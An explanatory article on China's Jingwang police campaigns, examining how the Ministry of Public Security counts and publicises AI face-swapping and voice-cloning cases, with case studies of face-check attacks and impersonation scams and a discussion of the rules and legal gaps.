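# China's "Jingwang" police campaigns against AI face-swapping and voice-cloning crime

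## What are the Jingwang campaigns, and how do they report results?

Jingwang (净网, "clean the net") is the yearly national operation against online crime run by China's Ministry of Public Security. Each campaign is named for its year, as in "Jingwang 2026". Its targets include hacking, the trade in stolen personal data, online rumours, paid manipulation of comments, and crimes that use AI to imitate another person's face or voice. In August 2023 the ministry announced 79 solved cases and 515 suspects for face-swapping fraud, according to the state news agency Xinhua in *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). Nearly all the public evidence on these crimes comes from the police, directly or through state media, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the campaigns run and what the police count.

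The Ministry of Public Security is China's national police authority and oversees about 1.9 million officers. Its tasks include criminal investigation, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and drug enforcement, according to NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry. NIDS thinks several of these tasks extend to people and groups who might threaten Communist Party rule. The public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau leads Jingwang, while the cybersecurity departments of provincial and city police forces do most of the investigating.

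The police share responsibility for cybersecurity with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which the government created in 2014 to coordinate policy between agencies. The Ministry of Public Security never fully handed over its cybersecurity work, and the two bodies argued for years over standards and reviews, according to *Translation: Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities*, from the Stanford project DigiChina. A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), may clarify their roles on crime. It would put the ministry in charge of preventing and fighting cybercrime, with the regulator and other departments acting within their own remits.

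### How a campaign year runs

A special operation (专项行动) is a time-limited nationwide police drive. The ministry picks the offences, forces across the country pursue them at the same time, and the ministry then announces the results. It runs similar drives against other kinds of crime, such as "Kunlun 2020", which began in May 2020 and targeted counterfeit goods and food and drug offences. The ministry announced the results at a press conference the following April. Xinhua's *Chinese police solve 21,000 IPR violation, counterfeit-product cases* (2021) also lists 3,800 cases from the first quarter of 2021 under that operation, so an operation's figures can extend beyond the year in its name.

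Scholars call this kind of policing campaign-style governance. *中國網絡的運動式治理* (2013), an article on earlier internet campaigns in the journal *Twenty-First Century*, contrasts such campaigns with routine legal supervision and technical regulation. It argues that governments choose campaigns because they are quick and have visible effects, which help legitimise the government. It also warns that heavy use of campaigns gets in the way of settled rules for state power and citizens' rights online. If visible results do help legitimise the government, publishing impressive results is part of a campaign's purpose, and the ministry is likely to choose and present its numbers accordingly.

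The Ministry of Public Security's release of 17 September 2026, *公安部公布打击整治网络违法犯罪10起典型案例* (2026), follows the usual format. The ministry credits the campaign to a deployment by its Party committee and says that police targeted the offences the public complains about most. It then gives a national total for the year so far (more than 36,000 cases), a paragraph on each of seven kinds of offence, and ten "typical cases" from named places. The counts for these seven kinds add up to only about 22,000, and the ministry does not describe the remaining cases. Li (2026), in *今年以来累计侦办网络违法犯罪案件3.6万余起*, reported that the figures came out during national cybersecurity week.

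A typical case (典型案例) is one that the authorities choose to publicise as an example. They may want to warn the public, showcase a long investigation, or both. The cases are not a random sample, so ten of them are a poor guide to how common each kind of crime is. One entry can also cover several cases, as the extortion entry in the September release does.

### Where the name comes from

At the August 2023 press conference, Sun Jinfeng, a senior official in the cybersecurity bureau, said the ministry had run "clean cyberspace" campaigns focused on personal-information crime every year since 2020, Xinhua reported. This does not mean that Jingwang began in 2020, although the state-run newspaper Global Times' *Chinese police close 36,000 personal information violation cases in 3 yrs* (2023) dates the launch of "a special campaign to regulate the internet" to that year.

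The earliest clear use of the name was for a six-month campaign that the ministry began in July 2015, though the police may have used it for a campaign of their own before then. China Daily's *净网行动 (jingwang xingdong)* (2015), published that August, explained the phrase and said the campaign targeted cyberattacks, online theft and internet fraud, with local police working under the ministry's unified command. By mid-August, less than two months into the campaign, the ministry was already reporting 7,400 cases and 15,000 suspects. China Daily presented these numbers as the campaign's results, but The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, noted that the ministry had not said what period the arrests covered and had mentioned a case from the previous December. Some of the 15,000 may well predate the campaign.

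For the next few years, the English-language reports describe the campaigns without giving the Chinese name. China Daily's *Crackdown on internet crimes leads to arrests* (2019) describes a ten-month "campaign to clean up the internet" that began in February 2018 and produced 57,000 cases and 83,000 suspects. A new round began on 22 January 2019 and produced 45,000 cases and more than 60,000 suspects in ten months, according to China Daily's *Internet crime crackdown leads to 60,000 arrests* (2019). These are very probably Jingwang 2018 and Jingwang 2019. China Daily's *2021年公安机关侦办网络犯罪6.2万起* (2022) gives the name in Chinese, as "净网2021".

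So Sun's remark is best read as about emphasis. The campaigns already targeted personal-information crime before 2020, with more than 5,000 such cases in 2018, and they kept targeting other crimes afterwards. In 2021, personal-information crime and hacking together made up about 18,000 of 62,000 cases.

Several other Chinese operations have the same name or one close to it:

- The national anti-pornography office ran "Clean Web 2014" (净网2014) from mid-April to November 2014. It was a drive against obscene material, and the ministry co-signed the notice, which survives in translation as DigiChina's *Announcement Concerning Launching a Special Campaign to Attack Online Obscenity* (2014). The police were therefore taking part in a "净网" campaign a year before the one they ran themselves. The compilers of a University of Hong Kong glossary for interpreters put news reports about both under one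 entry, HKU's *“Cleaning the Internet” 淨網行動*.
- Jianwang (剑网, "sword net") differs by one character and concerns copyright piracy. The National Copyright Administration leads it, again with the ministry's help, and 2014 was its tenth year, according to China IPR's *Top 10 Internet “Sword Action” Piracy Cases For 2014* (2015).
- Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright") is the internet regulator's series of campaigns, mostly about content and platforms. One round, which began with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* (2026), was a two-month drive against malicious hype about companies. The notice went to the regulator's provincial offices, not to police forces.
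- Huwang (护网, "protect the net") does belong to the ministry, but it is mainly about organisations that fail to secure their systems and data. The Ministry of Public Security's *公安机关深入开展“护网—2026”专项工作* (2026) has 38,000 administrative cases, separate from the Jingwang total of the same day.

In 2018 and 2021 the ministry included penalties on tens of thousands of internet companies in Jingwang's results. In 2026 it reported that kind of enforcement under Huwang, so a comparison of Jingwang results across those years has to leave out the company penalties. The division between the two campaigns is not strict. One of the ten Huwang examples in 2026 involves an individual in Kunming who wrote a script to break into other people's servers, which looks much like an ordinary hacking case.

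### What the numbers count

The basic unit in the reported results is the case. Chinese announcements describe police work on a case with two verbs, 侦办, translated as "investigated" or "handled", and 侦破, translated as "solved" or "cracked". In its September 2026 release, the Ministry of Public Security used "handled" for the national total and the hacking cases and "solved" for the personal-information cases, but defined neither word. "Solved" seems to mean that police have worked out what happened and who did it. It doesn't mean the case is finished, because the ministry described a set of extortion cases as solved and, a few lines later, as still under investigation.

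The usual verb for people in the campaign reports is 抓获, "caught". English reports often translate this as "arrested", but formal arrest (逮捕) is a later step that requires a prosecutor's approval or a court's decision. For the 2021 campaign, the ministry reported 103,000 suspects 抓获. Xinhua's *China handles 62,000 cybercrime cases in 2021* (2022) describes them as "captured", while *Public security department reviews cybercrime crackdown in 2021* (Yang, 2022) describes the same suspects as "arrested". When an English article gives a number of arrests in a Jingwang campaign, "caught" is the safer reading unless the Chinese text uses 逮捕.

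The other terms describe what may happen next. The examples in the table come from the ten typical cases of September 2026.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caught (抓获) | Police have apprehended the person | 24 people suspected of extortion |
| Criminal compulsory measures (刑事强制措施) | Restrictions on a suspect in a criminal case, ranging from bail to detention and formal arrest | 7 of those 24 |
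| Administrative punishment (行政处罚) | A penalty such as a fine or short detention, without a criminal trial | A sports fan who insulted an athlete online |
| Prosecution (提起公诉) | Prosecutors have brought the case to court | 21 people accused of selling shoppers' order data |
| Conviction | A court has found the person guilty | None of the ten cases |

Adding these figures together can count the same people more than once, as the extortion example shows. Police in Zhejiang, Guangdong and Fujian found four groups that posted bad publicity about new films and television shows, then charged fees to "protect" them. Police caught 24 people and placed seven of them, the main suspects, under compulsory measures. The ministry did not say what happened to the other 17. If prosecutors later charge the seven, they will also appear in the prosecutors' own statistics. Between January and June 2026, prosecutors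 took 77,000 people to court over online crimes, China Daily reported in *China's procuratorates intensify cyberspace governance* (2026). That figure covers internet crime generally, whether or not a case began in Jingwang.

The ratio of suspects to cases also varies, since one person can commit many offences and one offence can involve a large gang. The 2021 campaign had more suspects than cases, but Xinhua's *Beijing police crack over 6,600 Internet-related cases* (2018) reports about 3,100 suspects in 6,600 cases in Beijing in 2018.

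Interim totals can also lead to double counting. Part-way through 2021, the ministry announced a total of more than 80,000 suspects in 37,000 cases, which Ukrainian News reported abroad in *Over 80,000 suspects detained for internet-related crimes in 2021* (2021). The year-end total for the same campaign, 103,000 suspects in 62,000 cases, presumably includes the earlier one.

### The techniques and the rules on them

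AI face-swapping replaces one person's face with another's in an image, video or live call. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech that imitates their voice. A criminal can use either to convince a victim that a friend, relative or boss is calling.

Other crimes aim to get past automated identity checks. Many Chinese online services require a real-name account, one tied to a verified identity, and often verify it by comparing the user's face with an official photo. To prevent someone from holding up a picture, the system adds a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, for instance by asking the user to blink or turn their head. Criminals can get around this with an animated photo, a still portrait that AI has turned into a video in which the face blinks, nods or turns. The material they need is easy to get. Li Tong, another ministry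 official at the August 2023 briefing, said that criminals mainly used photos, especially those from identity cards, together with names and ID numbers, Global Times reported.

By then China had rules on these techniques. The internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued them in November 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. The rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), call the technology "deep synthesis" and define it broadly enough to include face replacement, face manipulation, text-to-speech and voice conversion.

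Most of the duties fall on companies that offer such tools. They must verify their users' identities, keep logs and put a technical marker in what the tools produce. If a swapped face or imitated voice could mislead the public, they must also label it conspicuously, and nobody may remove the label. If a tool edits faces or voices, they must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent.

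The regulator coordinates enforcement. The police supervise deep synthesis services within their remit and can inspect providers, who must cooperate and supply technical help and data. Police can also penalise breaches of public-order law themselves. The provisions refer to existing criminal law for more serious breaches and create no new offence of face-swapping. A fraudster who runs the software privately has no reason to label anything, and the police have to base the case on how the fraudster used the fake, such as to take a victim's money or misuse personal data.

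## What did the ministry announce about face-swapping in August 2023?

The press conference on 10 August 2023 was about the theft, sale and misuse of personal information such as names, phone numbers and shopping records. AI face-swapping was a small part of it. Xinhua's English report opened with the 515 face-swapping suspects, but *Crimes involving stolen personal data increasing, ministry warns* (Yang, 2023), China Daily's report on the same event, did not mention face-swapping.

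The outlets quoted three officials from the ministry's cybersecurity bureau. Sun Jinfeng was the bureau's political commissar, the officer responsible for Party work. Li Tong was a deputy head, and Huang Xiaosu was a senior technical officer.

### What the officials said

Sun talked mostly about the trade in personal data. Police had investigated far more of these cases in 2021 and 2022, and Sun linked the rise to the growing value of data, Global Times reported. Criminals got the data by posing as customer service staff, hacking, paying insiders and collecting it through mobile apps, according to Yang. Others processed it, resold it or laundered the money. Sun called this trade an "underground big data industry" and said it fed telecom fraud, nuisance calls and paid online posting. Since 2020, police had caught about 2,300 insiders at organizations such as phone companies, hospitals, insurers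 and delivery firms.

Huang explained how stolen data is processed. One method is to match separate datasets, such as identity records and shopping records, and add new labels to make a new dataset. Another is to make animated photos for face recognition.

Li discussed the next step, in which criminals use such material to get past face verification, and said that police and state laboratories had tested the face-recognition systems of major apps and told the operators what to fix. In the press reports, neither Li nor Huang mentioned fake video calls to a victim's friends or family, which were what most people worried about face-swapping had in mind that summer.

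*Police target high-tech-related personal data crimes* (2023), a fuller China Daily report that the Guyanese news site Village Voice News reprinted, describes two cases. In one, which did not involve AI, the owner of a children's photo studio in Jinan, Shandong province, got people's details from employees of local businesses, hired callers to pester those people, and sold the data on. In the other, a fraudster used face-swapping on a video call to pose as a relative of a Shandong man surnamed Feng, who transferred 300,000 yuan (about $41,600).

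The ministry may not have presented Feng's case that day. *《孤注一掷》热映，这种新型诈骗逐渐猖獗* (2023), a longer bilingual account from China Daily that a Hunan news site carried on 18 August, credits the case to the Shandong police. The video call lasted seven seconds. The caller then blamed a bad connection, switched to text and sent fake screenshots of a transfer to Feng, who was supposed to pass the money on. When the money didn't arrive, the caller pressed Feng to pay first. Police traced the receiving bank card to a gold shop in Guangdong and caught three people, then three more. The six had separate jobs, such as buying gold, moving money and dealing with the people above them. Police were investigating them for assisting online crime. Neither China Daily article mentions anyone who made the fake video.

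### The two sets of figures

The ministry reported 79 face-swapping cases with 515 suspects and, since 2020, 36,000 personal-information cases with 64,000 suspects. The larger figures combine the results of the yearly Jingwang campaigns, according to *2023年上半年度中国手机安全状况报告* (2023), a half-year report by the security company 360 that cites the state broadcaster CCTV. For comparison, the Chinese government's website, gov.cn, gives results for the 2020 campaign alone.

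| | Cases | Suspects | Suspects per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI face-swapping | 79 | 515 | 6.5 |
| Personal-information crime since 2020 | 36,000 | 64,000 | 1.8 |
| Personal-information crime, 2020 campaign | 3,100 | 9,700 | 3.1 |

On average, the face-swapping cases had more than three times as many suspects as personal-information cases in general. This is consistent with crimes that need several people. Feng's case had at least six suspects, all of whom seem to have worked on the financial side, so many of the 515 suspects may never have used face-swapping software. But with only 79 cases, a few large gangs could have raised the average, and police may prefer to target larger groups in a special operation. The published figures have no breakdown by case or role.

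The ratio of suspects to cases also varies a lot within personal-information crime. If the 36,000 cases include the 3,100 from 2020, police solved nearly 33,000 between the start of 2021 and the press conference, with only about 1.7 suspects per case. The annual number of solved cases would then be roughly four times the 2020 figure. Sun attributed the increase to more crime, but more police effort or broader counting could explain some of it.

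The 79 face-swapping cases are equivalent to about 0.2% of the 36,000, but this is only a comparison of size, because none of the outlets makes clear whether the 36,000 includes them. Sun mentioned face-swapping while discussing new technology and personal-information crime, which suggests that it does. But the fuller China Daily report says police "also" solved the 79 cases, which suggests they were counted separately, and Chinese law treats fraud and infringing personal information as separate offences.

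### Were they fraud cases?

Xinhua described the 79 cases police solved as fraud cases, but the Chinese text of China Daily's bilingual article calls them only "related cases" (相关案件). It says police launched the operation because face-swapping had led to members of the public being deceived (欺诈), a broader term than 诈骗, the name of the crime of fraud. A later academic article, Gao, Sun, Cai and colleagues' *人工智能犯罪与我国对策研究* (2025), differs again, crediting the 79 cases to Jingwang. Gao Jianxin is a deputy director of the Beijing police, and several co-authors are also police officers.

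| Source | Description of the 79 cases | Period | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | Fraud using deepfake face-swapping | None | A special campaign |
| Global Times | Crimes using "AI face changing" | None | A special campaign in response to these crimes |
| Village Voice News (China Daily) | Cases of AI face alteration | None | None |
| China Daily's bilingual article, Chinese text | "Related cases" | "In 2020" | A special joint operation |
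| China Daily's bilingual article, English text | Cases related to AI face alteration | "Since 2020" | None |
| Gao and colleagues | "AI face-swapping" cases | None | Jingwang |

Li's and Huang's remarks also suggest a category wider than fraud. *“AI换脸诈骗潮”来了？* (Yu, 2023), a newspaper feature from that June, covered fake calls to victims as well as attacks on face checks, which let criminals misuse bank cards or register phone cards illegally. 360 found criminals doing both in the first half of 2023. If the 79 cases include attacks on face checks, some may have had no victim who was tricked into paying, so "face-swapping cases" is the safer description.

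### Which years does the figure cover?

The operation's date is unclear. The English half of the bilingual article has "since 2020", the Chinese half has "in 2020", and Global Times mentions the operation right after a fraud from April 2023, which makes it sound recent.

"Since 2020" is the most likely reading. The ministry's other main totals that day ran from 2020, and the Chinese sentence would match the English one if the writer had dropped the two characters for "since" (以来). It would also be odd to announce a result from 2020 alone at a press conference in August 2023. But the translator could have taken "since 2020" from the neighbouring figures, and a special operation lasting more than three years would be unusual. The Chinese term is 专项会战, roughly "special joint battle". According to 360, the ministry used 会战 in 2023 for a drive against telecom fraud in four provinces. That drive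 sounds much shorter. If the 79 cases come from a similar one, the count covers only the face-swapping cases police solved during it.

Gao and colleagues name Jingwang without giving a year, so there is no good basis for attributing the 79 cases to Jingwang 2023 alone.

Face-swapping looks uncommon next to personal-information crime in either period, though the exact share differs. If police solved all 79 face-swapping cases in 2020, those cases would equal about 2.5% of the 3,100 personal-information cases in that year's campaign. If police solved all 79 in the first seven months of 2023, the figure would be about 1%, assuming they solved the roughly 33,000 later personal-information cases at a steady rate.

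### The June denial

Two months earlier, the police had been downplaying the problem. In May 2023, police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, publicised the case that Global Times later mentioned, in which a fraudster on a video call got a company's legal representative to transfer 4.3 million yuan. China Daily (2023) reported that the case caused a stir on social media. On 24 May, the Internet Society of China, an industry body, warned that using AI for fraud and slander was becoming more common. According to Chen's (2023) magazine article *为何AI诈骗成功率那么高？*, the claim that AI fraud was "breaking out nationwide" trended several times on the social media site Weibo.

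In Xinhua's *“AI诈骗潮”真的要来了？* (2023), which a newspaper printed on 9 June, the police said that this claim was untrue and that such fraud made up a very small share of cases, with fewer than 10 in the whole country. An officer on the ministry's list of experts said the crime was hard to commit at scale because each attempt is expensive. The fraudster must collect identity details, many face images and voice recordings of the person to imitate, steal that person's account on the messaging app WeChat, and know how the person and the victim are related. In a longer version of the dispatch, *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), the officer added that established types of fraud tend to break out in many places at once, and that AI fraud had not. The officer also thought that press reports had got typical details of some cases wrong.

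The police said the trend deserved close attention and warned that criminals could abuse apps that swap faces with one tap. The industry ministry said an outbreak of such abuse was becoming more likely because the software now needed less data and computing power and could run on a phone.

Chen wrote that cases in China had clearly increased since the start of 2023 and that the sums were growing. This and the police account could both be true, since a rise from one or two cases to nine would be a clear increase and still leave the crime very rare. The police solved 464,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2022, according to 360. Ten cases would be about 0.002% of that total, and 79 would be under 0.02%.

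The June figure of "fewer than 10" cases is harder to reconcile with the 79 solved cases reported in August. The June figure was for cases that had occurred, and police cannot solve more cases than have occurred. They might have uncovered about 70 more in two months, but the two figures more likely cover different things. Police gave the June figure in response to a rumour about criminals imitating people's faces and voices to trick their friends and relatives. The August figure probably also includes attacks on facial-recognition checks and cases going back to 2020. A low figure also suited the police in June, when they wanted to calm the public, and a high one suited them in August, when they had a campaign's results to present. The two numbers are therefore poor evidence that face-swapping fraud grew eightfold over the summer.

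## How do the crimes work, and what do the publicised cases show?

Chinese police and news media use "AI face-swapping" for two different crimes: attacks on facial-recognition checks, and impersonation scams that fool a person. An attack on a facial-recognition check needs only a photo and a few personal details, so a gang can repeat it thousands of times, and the people in the photos may never find out. An impersonation scam requires research on each victim.

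Jiang Guoli, head of the Ministry of Public Security's criminal investigation bureau, told a press conference in July 2026 that criminals used AI to forge identities, break into government and company systems, and steal data and property. They also used it to pose as acquaintances or authority figures, according to Science and Technology Daily's *公安部：多措并举应对“AI换脸”“深度伪造”等新型技术犯罪* (2026).

### Face-check attacks

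The most detailed public account of a face-check attack comes from Jiaozhou, a city within Qingdao in Shandong province. As Xinhua's *揭秘“AI换脸”诈骗黑色产业链* (2026) tells it, the gang worked in four steps:

1. The suspects bought personal records through an overseas chat app for 5 to 10 yuan each. The records included a name, an ID number and an ID photo. Police said such data came from hackers who had broken into poorly protected institutions and from insiders, and passed through several resellers.
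2. With overseas AI tools, the suspects enlarged and sharpened the photos and made videos in which the face blinked or shook its head.
3. They registered accounts in bulk on mainstream social media and short-video platforms, using phones simulated on cloud servers. When a platform asked for a face check, their software supplied the prepared video in place of the camera's picture.
4. They sold the accounts, many of them for 30 to 50 yuan. Buyers used them to advertise overseas gambling and pornography sites, because platforms give real-name accounts more freedom to post.

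Police caught 14 suspects in four provinces and seized more than 50,000 synthetic videos, 60 cloud servers and over 80 computers and phones. Most were unemployed and in their twenties, and the youngest had just turned 18. The suspects had sold more than 80,000 accounts and made over 600,000 yuan. By June 2026 the case was with prosecutors.

The police and Xinhua call this face-swapping, even though none of the four steps puts one person's face on another's. That makes it more likely that the ministry's 79 cases from August 2023 included face-check attacks. Legal Daily's *Legal Institutions Crack Down on AI Crime to Uphold Rule of Law* (2024) also supports this, because although it calls the 79 cases fraud, it describes the operation as a drive against the leaking of ID photos and similar images. It also places the operation under Jingwang and dates it to 2023, which is evidence that the count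 does not go back to 2020.

The money figures in the Jiaozhou case are hard to reconcile. Gains of 600,000 yuan from 80,000 accounts come to about 7.5 yuan per account, but if the gang had charged 30 to 50 yuan for each one, it would have taken in 2.4 million to 4 million yuan.

If the 600,000 yuan is profit, costs explain part of the gap. Records for 50,000 videos would have cost 250,000 to 500,000 yuan, assuming one record per video. But even at the lowest quoted price, that leaves about 1.3 million yuan unexplained, which seems a lot to spend on servers and phones. Discounts may explain some of the rest, since Xinhua gives the 30 to 50 yuan price only for "many" of the accounts, and someone buying thousands at once would expect to pay less. Police may also have traced only some of the income, because the trade ran mostly on cryptocurrency and on software with servers abroad.

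The 600,000 yuan is unlikely to be the gang's whole revenue, because the records alone could have cost most of that. It is more likely either profit or the part of the revenue that police could document.

Other criminals use animated photos to get into existing accounts. In a Nanjing case, a man surnamed Fu bought more than 1.95 million personal records online and made videos in which the victim's head turned and mouth moved, according to CCTV News' *Can “AI face-changing” bypass facial recognition defenses?* (2025). Fu got into 23 people's payment accounts and changed the payment password and phone number on five of them. He used one victim's bank card to buy two mobile phones for a total of 15,996 yuan. In October 2024 a district court sentenced him to four years and six months in prison.

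Fu had tried several payment platforms, and only one accepted the fake videos. A prosecutor said that a face scan alone was enough to change a password on that platform. Fu stole very little relative to the number of records he held, so finding a platform with a weak check was evidently harder than getting the data. He probably received the long sentence more for the 1.95 million records than for the two phones.

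A student in Changsha used the same general method to steal a larger sum, over 50,000 yuan. The student bought the forgery tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

The method is also older than the 2023 alarm about AI fraud. The criminal law article *AI换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏* (Liu and Jiang, 2024) describes a group that in 2018 turned ID photos into 3D heads and opened more than 1,700 accounts on the payment service Alipay. The group wanted the sign-up bonus of at least 28 yuan per account. In 2020, other offenders fooled the face check on a traffic-police app and charged drivers' penalty points to strangers' licences.

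### Impersonation scams

In a consumer warning, China's National Financial Regulatory Administration (2023) described how impersonation scams usually work. The criminals contact someone while posing as, for example, a shop's customer service agent, a recruiter or a possible romantic partner, and record the person's voice or face. They use the recording to make fake audio or video, then ask the person's friends and relatives for a loan, an investment or emergency help. They move the money on as soon as it arrives.

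Faking a live video call takes more material. Wu Kegang, who heads the Ningxia regional police's anti-fraud centre, said that software could now swap faces during a call, but that training it took many photos from different angles. *AI诈骗形式多样* (2025), the newspaper feature that quotes Wu, describes a case from Yinchuan, Ningxia's capital. A department manager got a video call from "the boss" and transferred 200,000 yuan within about 15 minutes. The manager discovered the fraud that afternoon, when reporting to the real boss in person.

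The best-known case is a 4.3 million yuan fraud in April 2023. According to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023), Guo, the legal representative of a technology company in Fuzhou, Fujian province, received a WeChat video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller claimed to be bidding for a project in another city, asked to pass the money through Guo's company account, and promised to pay Guo first. After the caller sent an account number and a screenshot of a bank transfer, Guo sent the 4.3 million yuan in two payments.

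Guo discovered the fraud when he called the real friend. Fuzhou police traced the receiving account to a bank in Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, and police there stopped about 3.37 million yuan. The other 931,600 yuan was already gone. Baotou police publicised the case because of their role in it, although the victim was in Fujian.

The fraudster combined the fake call with a forged screenshot, which can be made without AI. Guo said that the caller had not asked for a loan, and that seeing the friend's face and hearing the voice had lowered his guard. The screenshot then made it seem that Guo would be passing on someone else's money. The fraudster in Feng's case in Shandong used the same combination.

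Police said the caller had used AI to imitate both the face and the voice, Yicai Global (2023) reported. China Daily mentions no arrest and no recovered software or recording, so the public evidence is Guo's memory of the call and what police said. Two years later, the feature that quotes Wu still opened with a businessman surnamed Guo and a friend's bid deposit, very probably the same case. Police would have had less reason to return to this case if they had many well-documented live-video frauds.

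Scams that use only a cloned voice are simpler. A lawyer quoted in *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026) said that a few seconds of speech from a short-video platform were enough to make a convincing copy. In Huangshi, Hubei province, three elderly people each lost 20,000 yuan on one day in April 2025. One, surnamed Ding, answered the landline and heard a tearful "grandson" say he had injured a classmate and needed money to settle the matter. A man surnamed Wu came to collect the cash and called the "grandson" again in front of Ding.

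Wu was a courier. A friend had offered him at least 1,500 yuan a day to pick up money, and he left the cash at a remote spot for someone he did not know, according to CCTV's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* (2025). The callers were abroad. The court sentenced Wu to two years and one month in prison for fraud.

The evidence of voice cloning in this case is thin. The victims all said they had heard their grandsons, but the grandsons had not called. A judge told CCTV that the court had concluded from this that the callers used AI, but mentioned no recording or software. A good mimic, or just a sobbing young man on a poor landline, could also fool a frightened grandparent. Wu was guilty of fraud either way, so the court had little need to settle the question.

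Beijing police report similar scams. At the end of 2025 a woman surnamed Zhang handed over 80,000 yuan to a caller posing as her grandson, and became suspicious when the caller asked for another 30,000 yuan the next day. Police detained eight suspects. Gao Shan of the Beijing police told Cao that such cases had surged in recent months, and that the callers preferred to call landlines because these usually do not show the caller's number. An official of the Supreme People's Court, China's top court, called such scams "alarmingly frequent". Neither gave a figure. The ministry does not appear to have published a separate count of voice-cloning cases, and in July 2026 Jiang gave a number for only one AI crime, rumour-spreading.

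### Which of these are Jingwang cases?

Almost none of the reports on these cases mention Jingwang.

| Case | Status | Offence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaozhou, accounts for sale | Local police case | Infringing personal information | With prosecutors in June 2026 |
| Nanjing, payment accounts | Court case | Infringing personal information; credit card fraud | Four and a half years in prison |
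| Changsha, payment accounts | Court case | Not named | Prison |
| Fuzhou, 4.3 million yuan | Local police case | Not named | Most of the money stopped |
| Yinchuan, fake boss | Local case in a police warning | Not named | Not reported |
| Huangshi, fake grandsons | Court typical case | Fraud | Two years and one month in prison |
| Beijing, fake grandson | Local police case | Not named | Eight suspects detained |
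| Livestream seller, 2026 | Ministry typical case under Jingwang 2026 | None (administrative penalty) | Punished by police |

The livestream seller, surnamed Xing, is the tenth case in a list that the ministry's cybersecurity bureau published on 24 November 2026. Xing used AI to take on a public figure's likeness without permission and sold goods in livestreams, according to *公安部网安局公布使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言10起典型案例* (Zhang, 2026). Most of the other nine cases involve invented news, such as a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing. Xing's case is much milder than the frauds above, and the ministry mentions no buyer who lost money.

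The personal-information cases in the Ministry of Public Security's September list do not involve fake faces either. In one, property-industry workers in Chengdu stole home-ownership data, which middlemen resold to estate agents and renovation firms.

How police divide their work may explain some of this. Jiaozhou's cybersecurity police handled the account-selling case, and the national cybersecurity police lead Jingwang. But Wu Kegang belongs to Ningxia's criminal investigation force, and Jiang heads the ministry's criminal investigation bureau. If impersonation scams mostly go to criminal investigators, Jingwang's results would leave out many of them, even if they are common.

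### Offences and gaps in the law

China has no separate offence of face-swapping, so the charges vary even between similar cases. Liu and Jiang report that the court in the Alipay bonus case convicted the group of both fraud and infringing personal information. In another case, the offenders bought personal data, got past a payment system's face check and emptied the victims' accounts, but the court convicted them only of theft.

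Liu and Jiang blame a doctrine under which a court punishes only the more serious offence when one crime is the means of committing another. The purchase of the victims' data can then be left out of the judgment. They want courts to sentence separately for each act, as the Nanjing court seems to have done with Fu.

Liu and Jiang also think that courts sometimes stretch the law. In the traffic-app case, the court convicted the offenders of illegally intruding into a computer system. That offence protects systems for state affairs, national defence and advanced science, and Liu and Jiang doubt that an app for traffic fines is one of these. They also think the offenders did not intrude, because they used the app in the ordinary way, though with a false face.

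Other Chinese scholars want a new offence of identity theft, which the United States has had since 1998. They argue, among other things, that the law deals firmly with data theft and the final fraud, but lightly with the misuse of identity in between. Liu and Jiang reply that a new offence would achieve little. It would have to carry a lighter penalty than the fraud it leads to, so courts would treat it as part of the fraud charge. If courts sentenced each act separately, the existing offences would be enough.

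This reply works well for Fu, who went on to steal, but less well for the Jiaozhou gang, which sold the accounts instead. Prosecutors can still charge the gang over the personal records, and Liu and Jiang would say that this is enough. But a data charge does not really describe the harm of putting 80,000 accounts in other people's names up for sale.

Gao and colleagues, the Beijing police authors, are more open to new law. They complain that the rules on AI are scattered across laws and regulations of different rank, leave responsibility unclear and are hard to apply. They propose new judicial interpretations, changes to the definitions of existing offences and, where needed, new offences. By their count, AI could play a part in 214 of the 1,071 main categories police use to classify cases, though this figure doesn't measure how many such crimes occur.

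A new offence would not solve the problem of reaching the people who make the fakes. The Huangshi court convicted a courier, and the suspects in Feng's case handled the money. Wang Bin, a senior judge at the top court, told Cao that courts also punish those who develop and sell face-swapping and voice-imitation tools, but none of the impersonation cases above includes such a defendant.

### Defences

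The police tests of face-recognition systems, which the ministry announced in August 2023, covered messaging, livestreaming, social media, shopping and payment apps. According to China Daily's bilingual article, police and state key laboratories chose apps with many users and obvious problems, and examined both face recognition and liveness checks. Gao and colleagues also list gaming platforms. None of these accounts includes the number of apps tested or the number that failed. The Jiaozhou gang's bulk registrations included accounts on mainstream social media, one of the kinds of service that police had tested, so the tests did not permanently fix the problem.

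Better detection would help, but it would still miss some fakes. A security specialist told CCTV News that the best systems catch more than 95% of fakes, for instance by detecting that the two eyes look in slightly different directions. If a system missed 5%, about 2,500 of the Jiaozhou gang's 50,000 videos would pass on the first try.

New rules on face recognition, *人脸识别技术应用安全管理办法* (2025), took effect on 1 June 2025. The internet regulator issued them with the ministry's agreement. Several provisions aim to limit the supply of stolen faces:

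- Organisations must keep face data on the recognition device and not send it over the internet, unless the person separately consents or other law allows it.
- They may keep the data only as long as necessary, and must protect it with measures such as encryption and access controls.
- Once they hold the faces of 100,000 people, they must register with the regulator's provincial office within 30 working days.

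These provisions do little about the ID photos already for sale. The rules also encourage organisations to verify people through the state's population database and online identity service, so that fewer companies need to collect faces.

Another provision bars organisations from using face recognition as the only way to verify someone if another method would work. This mainly gives users a choice, and the weakness in the Nanjing case could remain. A payment platform could offer a password to people who dislike face scans and still let in anyone who passes a scan. The Nanjing prosecutor wanted a second check as well as the face scan, but the rules do not require one, and they set no standard for liveness checks. The platform that Fu had attacked fixed its system after prosecutors sent it a warning letter, and the prosecutor said that they had found no further crimes of this kind.

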